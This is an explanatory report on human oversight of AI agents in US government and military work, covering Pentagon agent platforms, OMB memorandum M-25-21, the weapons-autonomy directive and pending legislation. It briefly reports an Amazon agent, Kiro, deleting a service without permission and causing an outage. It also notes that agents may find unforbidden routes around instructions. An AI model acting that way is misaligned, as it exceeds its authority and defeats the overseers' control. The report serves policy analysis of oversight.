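# Human oversight of AI agents in high-consequence government and defence work

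## AI agents, human oversight and the settings where errors cost most

Human oversight of AI agents consists of the arrangements people use to direct, check, correct and stop software that acts on their behalf. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by planning steps, using software tools and acting on the results. During 2026 the United States military used AI agents on a large scale, for tasks ranging from drafting memos to preparing targeting options for commanders. Officials have promised that people will still make the important decisions.

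The promise of human oversight matters most where a mistake is serious or hard to undo, such as striking the wrong building, cutting off a family's income, or taking down a network during an emergency. In such work, the person harmed by an error is usually not the person using the software. An officer can throw away a poor draft from a chatbot, but someone whose benefit payment has stopped may not learn for weeks that software was involved.

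### What makes a system an agent

A classifier is software that only puts an input into a category, such as labelling a photograph "truck" or a claim "irregular". A chatbot replies to text with text, and a person then decides what to do with the reply. An agent can also act on a user's instructions, for instance by replying to emails or updating software, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) explains.

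Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat agency as a matter of degree. On their account, a system has more agency the more it pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, acts without a human intermediary, and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. They also describe the typical parts of such a system. A model interprets the request and selects the next action. A control loop called an orchestrator calls the model repeatedly, splits the task into pieces and may assign some of them to other agents, called subagents. Tools connect the system to databases, sensors and other software. Memory holds material from the current session and sometimes from earlier ones. An interface lets a person direct, monitor and override the system. They offer this as a generic sketch, and a fielded military system may differ.

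Drafting an after-action report, the military's account of what went well and badly in an exercise or operation, shows how the parts work together. This modest job is among the most popular uses of agents on the Pentagon's unclassified platform. Suppose an officer types one sentence asking for a report on last week's exercise. The orchestrator passes the request to the model with a list of the available tools. The model returns a plan to find the exercise order, collect the units' logs, compare them and write the report. The orchestrator runs the first search and adds the results to working memory, and the model uses them to choose the next step. Two logs disagree about a time, so the model's next step is to check another source, one the officer never mentioned. A subagent summarises forty pages of radio traffic in one paragraph and returns only that paragraph to the main agent. After perhaps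 thirty steps, a draft appears on the officer's screen.

An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its steps, tool calls and intermediate results, and the officer has seen only the end of it. If the first search returned last year's exercise order, every later step will be consistent with that order and the draft will read well. If each step were right 99 times in 100 and errors were independent, a thirty-step run would be free of error about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰) and a hundred-step run about 37%. Real steps are not independent, because each output becomes the next input. Richard and colleagues conclude that variation builds up along the trajectory, so repeating the same instruction produces different trajectories and sometimes very different results.

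Memory is a further difficulty because an agent that has kept six months of context is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody changed its code. The agent may also be given new tools after approval. These concerns rest mainly on reasoning from how agents are built, and Richard and colleagues ran no experiments to test them. They drew on public documents, so classified programmes may handle some of these problems better than the public record suggests.

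### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on oversight usually describe it by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of machine decisions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts with nobody in a position to approve or stop it.

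The terms developed in discussions of weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches them to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, has a human in the loop. A supervised weapon, whose operator can monitor and halt an engagement, has a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. The directive's wording, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts the supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon, because the operator may override it but need not do anything for it to fire. This classification is easy to miss when an official offers "on the loop" as reassurance.

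The term "in the loop" is also broader than it sounds. It includes fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person chose earlier, without anyone approving the last seconds of flight.

An observer cannot tell from a drone's hardware what role its human operator has. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out its whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts a human in the loop. Software permissions and standing procedure together determine the operator's role, and a military could change either without building a new drone.

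For AI agents, the terms apply to individual actions, not to whole systems. In a single run, the agent drafting the after-action report might search the logs with nobody watching, tidy a shared folder while the officer looks on, and need approval before it submits anything. Saying that an agent "has a human in the loop" without specifying which action therefore gives a reader very little information. Breaking Defense recounts a case, first reported by the *Financial Times*, in which an Amazon agent called Kiro purportedly concluded that the best way to upgrade a service was to delete it and start again. It could do so without human permission, and a 13-hour outage followed.

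A system can also be designed so that the human's role changes over time. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, describes how Army Cyber Command brings into service the agents it has built to defend its networks. The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. People check their work and retrain them, and over time the command lets them operate inside the Army's part of the defence network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none had strayed so far and that the plan is to reduce the guardrails step by step. It is sensible to give a system more latitude based on its record, but a series of small relaxations can move the human from "in" the loop to "on" it to "out" of it without anyone having decided to make that overall change.

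### Weapons that select targets and software that offers options

Most of the agents that governments are now buying are decision-support software, not weapons. They give a person information or options but do not carry out the decision. This difference matters legally in the United States because the weapons directive applies only to weapon systems, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Just Security finds it unclear how, or whether, an agent that proposes courses of action to a commander fits the Pentagon's definitions. It also observes that autonomy may come to lie more in the network around a weapon than in the individual weapon.

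There is a reasonable case for treating decision support as the safer category, because a person with training and legal responsibility can reject a bad option before it harms anyone.

The opposing argument concerns what happens before the commander decides. An agent that picks which sources to consult also determines what the commander will know. Richard and colleagues argue that this gives the agent a share of the decision, often without the organisation ever having chosen to give it one. If an agent considers forty possibilities and displays three, the commander decides among those three, and no person has reviewed the other thirty-seven.

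Both arguments are sound, and they are about different things. Calling a system decision support identifies the human reader of its output as the safeguard, but it doesn't establish whether that reader is in a position to catch an error.

### What the Pentagon has in use

The most consequential publicly known example is Agent Network, which the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used for itself since September 2025) launched in June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The project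 builds on work by the contractors Lumbra, which supplies orchestration software, and Palantir, whose technology underlies the Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for targeting data.

The department says that "Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The word "autonomously" excludes an agent that settles on a target and acts alone, but the statement would still allow an agent to find a target, rank it and put it at the top of a commander's list. A product meant to transform targeting presumably does something close to that. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) described the project as battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Together, the two descriptions place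 agents at every stage of that sequence, with a person making the decisions. The department has also promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but the launch announcement contains no results and does not explain how a commander would see what the agents had left out.

GenAI.mil is much bigger, and its uses are mostly more routine. The Department of War opened the platform in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models for office work. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* introduced a Google tool on the platform that lets any of its three million personnel build a custom agent without coding, connect it to data and share it with a team.

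Counts of the resulting agents vary considerably. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents and had more than 1.2 million users (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). A month earlier, an official had told Breaking Defense that users had built over 103,000 agents. Perhaps many of those agents were never deployed, which would reconcile the two figures, though neither official defined the terms. By 26 June, Stanley's office was reporting "hundreds of thousands" of agents and over 1.6 million users (CDAO 2026). Google, the product's vendor, gives a figure of more than half a million agents in a page it sponsored, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*.

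The user numbers also conflict. In September, a senior official said that 1.7 million people had ever used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week, a senior official claimed more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The officials must have been counting different things, or one of the figures was out of date.

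None of these totals measures risk very well. In April the platform was recording about 180,000 sessions a week, each defined as one person using one agent once. That averages fewer than two sessions for each of the 103,000 agents, and since a popular agent can account for thousands, a great many must be nearly idle. The risk depends more on what the agents do. Much of their work is on unclassified networks, drafting material for a human to review. But Stanley also listed real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict among the uses, where a wrong answer would be more serious than a clerical error, and officials intend to bring the most capable commercial models to the secret and top-secret networks too.

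Agents are spreading outside the platform too. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, already has nearly 200 running autonomously (Konkel, 2026, *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). A defence intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* welcomed the opportunities but said it was a major challenge to track every agent's performance and nearly impossible to govern them all. Pentagon officials answer such worries partly by pointing to the platform's security authorisation, which is evidence that the agents handle sensitive information properly but has no bearing on whether a tired major will notice an error in a draft.

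### What "augment rather than replace" has to mean

Officials commonly say these systems augment people rather than replace them. Stanley has written of tools that "amplify human judgment", and said at the launch of Agent Network that it keeps human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. As expressions of attitude, these statements are unobjectionable but impossible to test. They become testable if they commit an agency to three things together: reserving the decision for a person, giving that person the means to reach a different answer, and ensuring that a refusal takes effect.

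A decision is reserved for a human when the agent cannot carry it out alone. Engineers can verify this by inspecting the agent's permissions and trying to make it act without approval. A written policy is weaker evidence, because an agent with access to the payment system can stop a payment even if the policy requires human approval.

To be able to reach a different answer from an AI agent's, the person reviewing what it proposes or does needs evidence beyond the agent's own summary, enough time and knowledge to weigh that evidence, and the standing to disagree with a system that superiors have paid for. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present does not establish oversight. Agents are opaque, they change, and they delegate, all of which makes it harder for an operator to keep an accurate picture of what the system is doing and leaves less time to step in. Richard and colleagues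 did not assess how well people can supervise agents, because that requires studies of human operators, which their review of testing practice did not cover.

A reviewer's refusal is effective only if it prevents the refused action, and ordinary design choices can stop it from doing so. A system may treat silence as consent after ten minutes. It may place a hold on a payment as soon as the payment is flagged, so that a reviewer who rejects the hold only starts the process of lifting it. An agent told not to use one route to its goal may find another that no one thought to forbid.

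An agency can satisfy any one of these conditions and fail the others. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case but sees only the recommendation has the formal power to decide, but no means of deciding differently. An analyst with full access to the evidence may write an excellent dissent that changes nothing. The public claims for Agent Network cover the first condition, that commanders decide. The department has published nothing comparable about what a commander can see beyond the options offered, or what happens to an option after a commander rejects it.

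### Two hypothetical cases

Two invented examples, one civilian and one military, make these conditions concrete. Neither describes a real programme.

In the benefits case, an agency pays monthly support to people on low incomes and gives an agent the goal of finding recipients who no longer qualify. Each night the agent searches payment records, employers' wage reports, and death and address records, and runs further queries where they conflict. For each person who appears ineligible, it prepares a file with a recommended suspension, a short reason and a draft letter. A caseworker reviews the file, and the payment continues until the caseworker approves the suspension. Typically, the agent errs because the wages belong to someone else with the same name and date of birth, or because the job ended before the report arrived. If the caseworker misses the error, the recipient may fall behind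 on rent before anyone hears an appeal. The agent can also miss someone who is ineligible, in which case the caseworker receives no file to review.

The headquarters case adapts a planning scenario from Richard and colleagues. A military staff gives an agent the commander's objective, such as keeping a port open during a crisis, and the agent drafts courses of action, which are candidate plans setting out forces, timings and risks. It delegates supply to one subagent, modelling possible strikes to another and planning intelligence collection to a third, then merges their work into three courses of action. It remembers earlier drafts and revises the plans without being asked when the weather or the enemy's positions change. A staff planner reviews the drafts and the commander chooses. The agent has no link to any weapon and cannot issue an order, so this is decision support by any definition.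 If the supply subagent relies on an old report that a bridge is open, and all three courses of action send fuel across it, the commander could compare them at length without finding the error.

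## Finding the rules that require a human decision

With both the benefits agent and the headquarters agent, a busy person signs off work that software has mostly finished, but the US rules for the two differ greatly. The benefits agency must follow a detailed White House memorandum on civilian AI, while the military staff will find very few rules written for software like theirs. No single statute specifies when federal agencies must leave a decision to a person, so a programme has to work out which class its system belongs to before it can know which requirements apply.

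The rules also require less human approval than officials suggest in speeches. Except where nuclear weapons are involved, neither of the two main rulebooks requires a person to approve every action an AI system takes.

### Sorting the system

A programme should start by finding out whether its software is part of a national security system. Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code includes in that category information systems that agencies use for intelligence, for cryptology, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon. It also includes systems that agencies must protect as classified at all times, and those critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems for routine administration, such as payroll, logistics and personnel management, do not count as critical.

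The civilian rules therefore cover some Pentagon systems and exempt others. They probably cover an agent that sorts applications for civilian jobs in the department. The headquarters agent is exempt as a national security use, because it exists to help a commander direct forces. The exemption depends on how an agency is using the AI, so the same commercial model can be covered in one use and exempt in another.

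For a national security system, the next question is whether it is a weapon system, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy applies only to weapon systems. Whether the work involves nuclear weapons is a separate question. The answers can differ between functions of the same agent, so it makes sense to classify each function separately. For example, an agent that orders spare parts for a missile battery and also suggests targets for it may have to meet two sets of rules.

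### The civilian test for high-impact AI

The civilian rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to executive agencies, including independent regulators and the military departments, but not to AI that is part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies need not follow its risk practices, although the memorandum encourages them to.

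Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI. An AI use is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
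- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid that category just by adding a reviewer. But it could argue that the agent's recommendation is not a "principal basis" for the decision, because a caseworker makes the decision and the recommendation is one input among several.

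That argument would be weak in the benefits case, where the agent chose the evidence, wrote the reason and drafted the letter. The agency's logs could help settle the matter. If caseworkers rarely open any other source and almost never depart from the recommendation, the recommendation is the basis for the decision, even if it is described differently in the procedure manual.

The memorandum also lists fifteen groups of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, detection of benefit fraud, medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, and hiring and firing in federal jobs. The list covers the benefits agent's work on both eligibility and fraud. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must document that finding for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

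### What the civilian rules ask of people

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI, two of them before deployment. First, staff must test the system in ways that reflect the results they expect in real use. If a vendor will not share its code or model, they must test it by sending queries and examining the answers. Second, the agency must complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process, examines the data, and considers effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in development looks for gaps, and a named individual then signs to accept the risk.

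Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its setting. This is very important for an agent that builds up memory or gains new tools after testing. Where appropriate, the agency must also give users and the public a way to send feedback, and take it into account.

The other three practices concern the people around the system most directly:

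- *Training.* Operators need periodic training and assessment, specific to the system in front of them, so that they can interpret its output and act on it.
- *Oversight.* Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm.
- *Appeals.* People whom an AI-enabled decision affects must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency may adapt an appeals process it already has.

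The oversight requirement depends on the word "suitable", which the memorandum leaves agencies to interpret. A footnote discusses a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation would be impracticable, so the agency must find another form of oversight. This exception is sensible, but the text does not limit automatic action to emergencies.

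M-25-21 does not require the caseworker in the benefits case to approve a suspension before it takes effect. The agency could let the agent stop payments on its own, have a supervisor review the weekly totals, and offer appeals afterwards. It would have to defend that arrangement as suitable, which ought to be hard when an error may leave someone unable to pay the rent. Still, prior approval in the example is a choice by the agency's designers, unless the benefit programme's own statute or constitutional due process requires it.

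A recipient could not sue to enforce the memorandum either, since it creates no rights for the public. Enforcement depends on the agency's own chief AI officer and on the Office of Management and Budget.

### Waivers, pilots and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

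An agency can be exempted from the minimum practices in two ways. Its chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out of a pilot where possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. Neither exemption is unreasonable, but a pilot that is repeatedly extended could run for a long time without the protections.

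Anyone checking a civilian programme can look for three public records: the agency's compliance plan, its annual inventory of AI uses, and its summaries of waivers and of findings that a listed use is not high-impact. An agency with no active waivers or findings must publish that fact. The Pentagon has the most agents of any department but the least public documentation, because it does not have to inventory its individual uses. All these records document procedures, so an agency's file on a system can be complete even if the system's reviewers catch no errors.

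### What the weapons directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version that a former official, writing in War on the Rocks, calls the world's first policy on such weapons. The official, who worked in the office that wrote the revision, recalls two misreadings of the 2012 version. Campaigners seemed to suspect a secret stock of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy banned autonomous weapons. Neither version bans them. Breaking Defense found that the revision clarified the process without adding major new limits.

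The central rule requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A separate provision requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, cited in the Congressional Research Service's primer, calls the term flexible because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The primer also explains that human judgement over the use of force means wider involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can therefore satisfy the directive by making those decisions before launch, with no human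 in the loop when the weapon strikes.

Whether a munition counts as autonomous depends largely on what the operator selected. A munition that attacks one particular formation of tanks chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model within an area, it is autonomous, because under the directive a model of tank is a type of target and not a "specific target group". The two missions might use identical hardware, but only the autonomous one can trigger senior review.

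The directive's requirements for the operator's interface are brief. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, including which actions they perform and which the system performs. It must provide transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. These requirements are useful, but they mostly concern the state of the weapon, so an interface could meet them all and still give an operator poor evidence about whether the object ahead is a legitimate target.

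Testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. Later software changes require new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement.

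Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, targets or environment change substantially.

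Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment, and certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. These weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

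### The revision ordered for September 2026

The 2023 text of the directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this put a fairly obscure document at the centre of an argument in Washington about whether the government has adequate guardrails for AI in bombing. As of early December no revised text appears to be public, and a programme should check the department's directives website before relying on the old one.

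The department is meanwhile building an organisation that would depend heavily on the directive. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command on 30 September to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the forces, with a target date of 1 October 2027 for establishing it. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November sets out plans to seek "service-like" and acquisition powers from Congress. The memo adds that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if legislation does not arrive. Neither article mentions a change to the directive or a waiver for the command.

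The directive applies throughout the department, so it would cover the new command. But the 2023 text names the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, and not the new command, as responsible for testing weapons, certifying operators and submitting systems for review. A command that develops and buys its own drones would need the same duties, so whoever drafts the revision faces the question of how to assign them.

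The public may not learn of a waiver under the directive, because the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify only Congress. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive and explain the reasons. The 2025 act adds yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These provisions inform Congress about the process but do not set any minimum human role.

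### Software that only recommends a target

The directive's last exclusion is for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This probably covers the headquarters agent, which has no link to any weapon, and may cover Agent Network if it only offers options to commanders. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to Army Cyber Command's network-defence agents or to an unarmed drone that finds targets for something else to hit.

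The result is odd because the directive does cover the same function inside a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify potential targets, point them out to operators and rank selected targets, as long as an operator decides which to engage. If a drone's software picks out a truck and shows it to the operator, who approves a strike, the directive's rules on interfaces, testing and training apply. Now suppose a separate agent finds the same truck in satellite images and puts it at the top of a commander's list, and the commander orders a strike with an ordinary missile. The human decision is much the same, but the directive may not apply to the agent.

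The directive may not cover software connected to a weapon, but its text does not settle the question. It relies on a separate departmental dictionary to define "weapon system", and a lawyer could argue that software connected closely enough to a weapon is part of the weapon. To be safe, a programme could follow the directive's interface and testing rules voluntarily.

One defence of the exclusion is that the directive exists to prevent unintended engagements by weapons, and a commander who orders a strike on bad advice is still answerable under the law of war. Another is that a directive covering everything that informs a targeting decision would cover maps and weather forecasts. A narrower rule could avoid this problem by covering only software that nominates, ranks or filters targets, whose errors a commander is most likely to mistake for findings.

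The civilian memorandum does not cover an agent that supports military command, because such an agent is part of a national security system. Until June 2026, the obvious place to look for rules was the national security AI framework of October 2024, which the Biden administration issued alongside National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices for high-impact ones. NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but that phrase almost certainly includes it, so agencies should not treat the framework as in force.

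The replacement, NSPM-11, is more general. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting legal obligations. The term "human oversight" appears only once, in a complaint that competitors neglect it.

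The White House presents the memorandum as removing bureaucracy while keeping rigorous oversight. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* places it within a wider effort to speed up AI development and roll back Biden-era oversight.

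Much depends on documents that the memorandum ordered others to write. The Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for national security systems, had until 3 September to issue an AI governance policy for those systems. The policy was to match the civilian rules as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters followed that instruction closely, the headquarters agent could face requirements for training, testing and oversight much like those for the benefits agent. A classified annex was due on the same day, so some of the rules may never be public.

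For now, the military staff can rely on the law of war, their rules of engagement and the department's five AI principles, which the defence secretary adopted in 2020. Under one of these principles, personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. These rules bind the commander, but they don't specify what information a planner must see before recommending a course of action, or how much time the planner should have to examine it.

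Suppliers have sometimes set their own limits, but these are fragile. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

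### What the Senate's 2027 defence bill would add

A bill before Congress would put more of this into statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its base text. The draft still urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

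The Senate draft keeps the directive's phrase about human judgement but makes the requirement stronger. The directive requires only designs that allow personnel to exercise that judgement, while the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". A programme could satisfy the directive with a well-designed screen that nobody has time to read, but it would be harder to show that the same screen satisfies the draft.

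Under the draft's version of the principle, systems would also have to permit human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The committee would write the existing review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Because the provisions address military AI as well as autonomous weapons, they might narrow the decision-support gap, depending on how the final text defines the systems it covers.

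The draft gives the Pentagon's operational test office the job of making sure that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The provisions are also only a committee draft and will not bind anyone unless they are enacted.

### Nuclear decisions

American officials have come closest to an unqualified promise of a human in the loop in their policy on nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The October 2024 framework barred agencies from removing that human, but the prohibition lapsed with the framework in June 2026.

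The remaining statutory provision is weaker. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 states a national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to execute a president's decision on nuclear weapons, but it attaches no penalty to that policy. A posture review is weaker still, because the next administration can replace it.

The 2027 Senate draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, it does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The draft is in one respect narrower than the 2022 commitment, which also covered actions that inform the decision. An agent that filters early-warning data might determine what a president with a few minutes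 to respond believes is happening, even though it does not make the decision to launch.

### "Appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

The main rival to the American standard is "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 began promoting in 2013 and that many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have adopted. The directive does not use the phrase. Both sides agree that humans should be responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about how close a person's decision has to be to a particular attack and who gets to decide that.

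A hypothetical munition can circle over a ten-kilometre square for two hours and strike any air-defence radar it finds. A commander studies the area, sees no civilians near the known radar sites and launches it. Ninety minutes later, the enemy moves a radar next to a clinic.

Supporters of meaningful human control would object that nobody has judged this attack. The law of war requires people to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and those facts can change after launch. It is also hard to assign responsibility if the commander could not have foreseen the strike. Their remedy is a minimum standard for every weapon: enough knowledge of the target and its surroundings, tight limits on time and area, and a real ability to call the weapon off. The word "appropriate" sets no such standard, and the officials who interpret it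 belong to the department that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns.

Defenders of appropriate human judgement can answer that the commander made the decision that counted by choosing that weapon, that square and those two hours. If a radar could plausibly move next to a clinic, good judgement calls for a shorter flight or another weapon. The directive already requires weapons to stay within the time and area the commander intended. Requiring approval for each strike could also make matters worse. Sailors under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for approval to be more than a reflex. Approval also requires a working radio link, and the former official in War on the Rocks notes that the war in Ukraine has shown how readily electronic warfare disrupts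 remotely piloted systems.

Some people who want strong human control also criticise the term "meaningful". An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls it vague, contentious and focused on the wrong aspects of the human role, and proposes "mindful" control, grounded in deliberate, conscious judgement. The criticism seems fair, but a programme manager would find "mindful" control just as hard to test for.

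The campaigners have the stronger argument about minimum requirements. A standard that can mean anything from approving each shot to approving a whole campaign protects nobody until someone specifies what it requires for a given weapon. The Pentagon's defenders are right that the final seconds are often a poor time for the human decision. A list like the one in the Senate draft is more useful to a programme than either phrase, because an engineer can check whether a stop control works or whether the system recorded why it chose a target.

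### What each class requires of people

The table sets out the position in early December 2026, and takes the January 2023 text of the weapons directive as still current.

| Class of system | Main rules | What people must do | Must a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, high-impact | M-25-21 | Train operators; provide "suitable" oversight; have an independent reviewer check the impact assessment and an official sign for the risk; offer human review and appeal when appropriate | No |
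| Civilian, not high-impact | M-25-21's general governance rules | Nothing specific to the system, beyond the agency's own policy | No |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09, without senior review | An operator selects each target or specific target group | Selecting the target, yes; timing the shot or guiding the weapon, no |
| Supervised weapon defending bases, ships or vehicles against objects | Directive 3000.09, without senior review | An operator watches and can end the engagement | No |
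| Other autonomous weapons that use lethal or kinetic force | Directive 3000.09, with senior review before development and before fielding | Commanders judge how, when, where and why to use it; senior officials approve it unless the deputy secretary waives review | No |
| Military decision support | Law of war, rules of engagement, the 2020 AI principles, NSPM-11 | The commander stays responsible for the decision; no public rule specifies how to review the agent's work | No rule specific to the software requires it |
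| Nuclear launch | Policy statement in the fiscal 2025 defence act; Senate prohibition pending | A person takes positive action to carry out the president's decision | Yes, as a matter of policy |

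## Deciding which judgements stay with people

The federal rules mostly leave it to each programme to divide work between people and agents. M-25-21 calls for "suitable" oversight, the weapons directive calls for "appropriate" judgement, and no public rule specifies which parts of military planning a person must do. Someone in each programme therefore has to go through the work and decide which tasks the agent does, which a person does and which they share. If nobody does, the division will probably follow the vendor's default settings.

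Human approval should be reserved for the decisions that most need it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes human participation as a scarce resource and urges researchers to "optimize the allocation of judgment". A caseworker who must approve forty routine database searches will have less attention left for the decision to stop someone's income.

### Four stages of a task

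One workable method starts by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The division comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a human factors paper meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A flood-warning service, for example, might collect and analyse river data with almost no human help but leave the mayor to decide whether to evacuate a town.

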